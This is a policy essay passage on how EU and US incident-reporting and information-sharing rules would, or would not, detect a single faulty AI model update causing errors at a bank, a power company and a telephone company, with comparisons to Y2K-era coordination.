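The EU's general cybersecurity law, NIS2, requires power and telephone companies to manage the risks from their suppliers, but not to submit their contracts on a common form. An energy regulator therefore cannot easily find every power company that uses a particular AI developer.

Another EU law, the Critical Entities Resilience Directive, deals with dependence between industries more directly. A power company that its government has named as critical must assess how far it depends on services from other sectors, and how far they depend on it. Telephone networks are exempt from this requirement because other laws cover them, so of the two industries that tested their links for Y2K, only the power industry has to record how much it depends on the other.

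EU rules on product security cover more industries. Since 11 September 2026, manufacturers have had to report flaws that attackers are exploiting and severe incidents that affect the security of digital products, according to the European Commission's *Cyber Resilience Act*. A manufacturer's report could reveal a weakness shared by a waterworks and a pipeline company, which the ICC's exception reports in 2000 would probably have missed. But these rules concern security, so they would probably not cover an error such as a model misreading a table after a badly tested update.

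In the United States, telephone companies must report large outages to the Federal Communications Commission and state on its forms what equipment failed. These reports could help identify a faulty part after an outage, but they don't show in advance what companies depend on. Britain's Critical National Infrastructure (CNI) Knowledge Base is meant to cover several industries.

### Who brings American industries together

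From 2006, the main forum for American infrastructure companies and the government was the Critical Infrastructure Partnership Advisory Council (CIPAC). It worked much like the sector working groups of 1998, with separate councils for each of 16 sectors. The Trump administration ended it abruptly in March 2025.

Companies soon became more guarded, as they had been before the 1998 law that protected Y2K information. Smart Cities Dive reported that several industry representatives said their sectors had stopped discussing some sensitive subjects with the government. The oil and gas industry stopped sharing the findings of its cybersecurity group until the government could restore legal protections, according to a policy brief from the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a think tank (FDD, 2026).

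The replacement, the Alliance of National Councils for Homeland Operational Resilience – Critical Infrastructure (ANCHOR-CI), came on 1 July 2026. It will have councils for single sectors, for regions and for industries that span several sectors, as well as cross-sector councils to deal with interdependencies. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), part of the Department of Homeland Security, runs it and approves its members. Its initial term is two years, which the department can renew.

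Sources disagree about whether companies will be safe to speak freely. FDD wrote that ANCHOR-CI keeps CIPAC's legal protections, while Smart Cities Dive reported that it lacks the old liability protections, though they are probably describing different protections. CyberScoop's *ANCHOR-CI could fix 20 years of broken government-industry collaboration*, an opinion article by a former CISA official, explains that the councils can still meet in private because they are exempt from the usual rules for advisory committees, but that this exemption has never protected records from freedom of information requests. A private meeting also does not settle whether a regulator or customer could later use what a company revealed. The security chief of the health industry's information-sharing centre told Smart Cities Dive that the government still needed to deal with this legal exposure.

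HSToday's *ANCHOR-CI* noted that the councils' founding notice left out many of the detailed procedures. In September CISA was still setting up the structure and completing a separate rule on reporting cyber incidents, according to Geller's *CISA is on the verge of filling hundreds of critical vacancies* (2026). The law behind that rule covers incidents that occur "without lawful authority", such as break-ins, so a mistaken update from a company's own supplier would probably not count.

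By November, CISA had also lost roughly a third of its staff under President Trump and had reduced its help to infrastructure operators (McKay, 2026, *Who's Going to Protect America's Infrastructure After Trump Gutted CISA?*). Its new strategy includes data-based guidance on dependence on outside suppliers but mentions AI only briefly (Geller, 2026, *CISA promises proactive critical infrastructure defense in new strategic plan*). CISA chose about 100 vital companies for talks about improving their security (Starks, 2026, *How CISA is prioritizing companies for talks about security improvements*). Those talks might uncover shared suppliers if CISA asked every company about its suppliers and compared the answers.

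The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 proposed an AI Information Sharing and Analysis Center, led by the Department of Homeland Security. Most existing centres of this kind serve one industry, but this one would share information across all critical infrastructure. Its proposed subject was threats to AI security, so it would suit reports of stolen models better than reports of faulty updates.

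By autumn 2026 the White House also had an AI task force, but CISA was not part of it. Geller's *As the White House touts its AI task force* (2026) reported experts' concern that the task force could struggle to work with infrastructure operators as a result. Geller's *White House AI task force faces expertise, partnership challenges* (2026) had raised the same concern a month earlier. The 2026 arrangement separated AI expertise from industry contacts, whereas Koskinen's council in 1998 had brought the agencies responsible for each industry into one body.

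### Proposals for something broader

The CyberScoop article's case for ANCHOR-CI's cross-sector councils is the nearest thing to a proposal for a new President's Council. The article argues that the old sector councils each looked at one industry, while a flaw at one cloud provider could harm hospitals, pipelines, factories, water companies and banks at the same time. The same argument justified the Y2K bodies, though the article does not mention Y2K. It suggests AI threats as a subject for one of the new councils.

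A council like that could ask each industry which models it uses and for what, but it would be advisory, and companies could decline to answer. HSToday also reports a concern that CISA's control over membership could slow the councils down and make industry members less candid. Koskinen found that companies cooperated with his Y2K council because it did not try to direct them.

Industry has started its own body, the Alliance for Critical Infrastructure. It mainly aims to change how the United States plans for a major cybersecurity crisis, according to Geller's *New cybersecurity industry coalition aims to lead US critical infrastructure protection* (2026). As a private group, it can meet before the government settles its legal protections. But it cannot require anyone to report incidents, and it was formed to deal with attacks, which are a different problem from ordinary AI errors.

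Three campaign groups, two members of the European Parliament and several researchers wrote to EU leaders in late 2026. Uuk reports that they asked the EU to support an international Technology Stability Board for AI, which Canada had proposed. They also objected that the most demanding parts of the AI Act rely on developers' own declarations, and wanted the EU to build the capacity to check them. The Senate committee had made a similar complaint about Y2K readiness reports. The letter is mainly about dangerous capabilities and loss of control, so a board with that purpose might pay little attention to a model that misreads invoices.

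Unlike the ICC, a permanent body could work on more than one problem, but it would have no fixed deadline to make agencies supply staff and information.

### One faulty update at three companies

Imagine that an AI developer in California updates its model at nine o'clock on a Monday morning. The new version sometimes skips the last row of a long table. Three of its customers have trouble that day:

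- A bank uses the model to read applicants' income records. It offers 40 people the wrong loan.
- A power company uses it to turn inspection notes into work orders. Twelve jobs are missing, and a supervisor adds them by hand on Tuesday.
- A telephone company uses it to prepare refunds. It leaves out 900 customers, who begin to complain a week later.

This is a common-mode failure, but no service stops. Under American rules, these are the authorities that might hear about it:

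| Authority | What companies must report | Would it hear about this? |
|---|---|---|
| The bank's federal regulator | Incidents that materially disrupt the bank, within 36 hours | No |
| Energy Department | Major disturbances, such as 50,000 customers without power for an hour, usually within six hours | No |
| FCC | Outages of at least 30 minutes that affect 900,000 user-minutes, within two hours | No |
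| California's Office of Emergency Services | Critical safety incidents, within 15 days | No |
| New York's AI office | Critical safety incidents, within 72 hours, from January 2027 | No |

The thresholds make sense for each regulator's own purposes. An outage of 900,000 user-minutes is equivalent to 30,000 people losing service for half an hour, and the FCC could not usefully investigate every billing error. But each company's problem is too small to report to its own regulator, and no authority is responsible for adding the problems up.

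The result would be much the same in Europe. The bank would have to report only major incidents to its supervisor, and the power and telephone companies only significant ones to their national cybersecurity authority. Forty wrong loan offers and twelve work orders added a day late would hardly count as serious harm under the AI Act either.

Now suppose that the same fault does more damage. The model drops the last line of a payment file, of a set of switching instructions and of a list of network changes. The bank's payments stop for a day, 60,000 homes lose electricity for two hours, and 100,000 people cannot make calls for an hour. If all three companies recognise the problem at ten o'clock on Monday, the American reports arrive in this order:

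1. By noon, the telephone company notifies the FCC.
2. By four o'clock, the power company reports to the Energy Department.
3. By ten o'clock on Tuesday night, the bank notifies its regulator, perhaps by telephone.

Three agencies then know about three serious failures, but none of the reporting rules requires the companies to name an AI model. The companies may not know at first that the model was responsible. The FCC shares its outage reports with the Department of Homeland Security, so CISA might be the first agency to suspect a connection. It would have to get the other two reports and ask each company what had changed on Monday morning.

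Europe would have a better chance. The power company and the telephone company would each have to send an early warning within 24 hours, in some countries to the same authority. The bank would have to notify its supervisor within a day of noticing the incident, and DORA provides for the supervisor to pass the details to the cybersecurity authorities. If the bank named the developer, the supervisor could also search the registers for other financial firms that had contracts with it, but could not find the power company or the telephone company that way.

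The developer is better placed than any of these authorities to find the fault. It knows when it released the update and who received it. It can test the old and new versions on the same table and see that only the new one skips a row. Complaints from two customers might be enough to make it investigate.

The supplier has a strong commercial reason to correct the fault, but less reason to announce it to customers who have not noticed. In the mild version of the case, none of the incident laws would require it to tell anyone. A federal banking rule requires some suppliers to warn the banks they serve about disruptions of four hours or more, but the mild fault disrupts nothing, and a warning to banks would not reach the power company.

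Voluntary reports to a single office could still work if enough companies used the model. Suppose each affected company has only a 5% chance of reporting its error and naming the model. With three companies, the chance that the office receives at least two such reports is about 0.7%. With 100 companies, it is about 96%, since 1 − 0.95^100 − 100 × 0.05 × 0.95^99 ≈ 0.96. Even a low reporting rate would therefore probably reveal a fault in a widely used model, provided the companies reported independently and someone compared the reports. The office would still learn of the fault a month late if the companies took a month to notice their mistakes.
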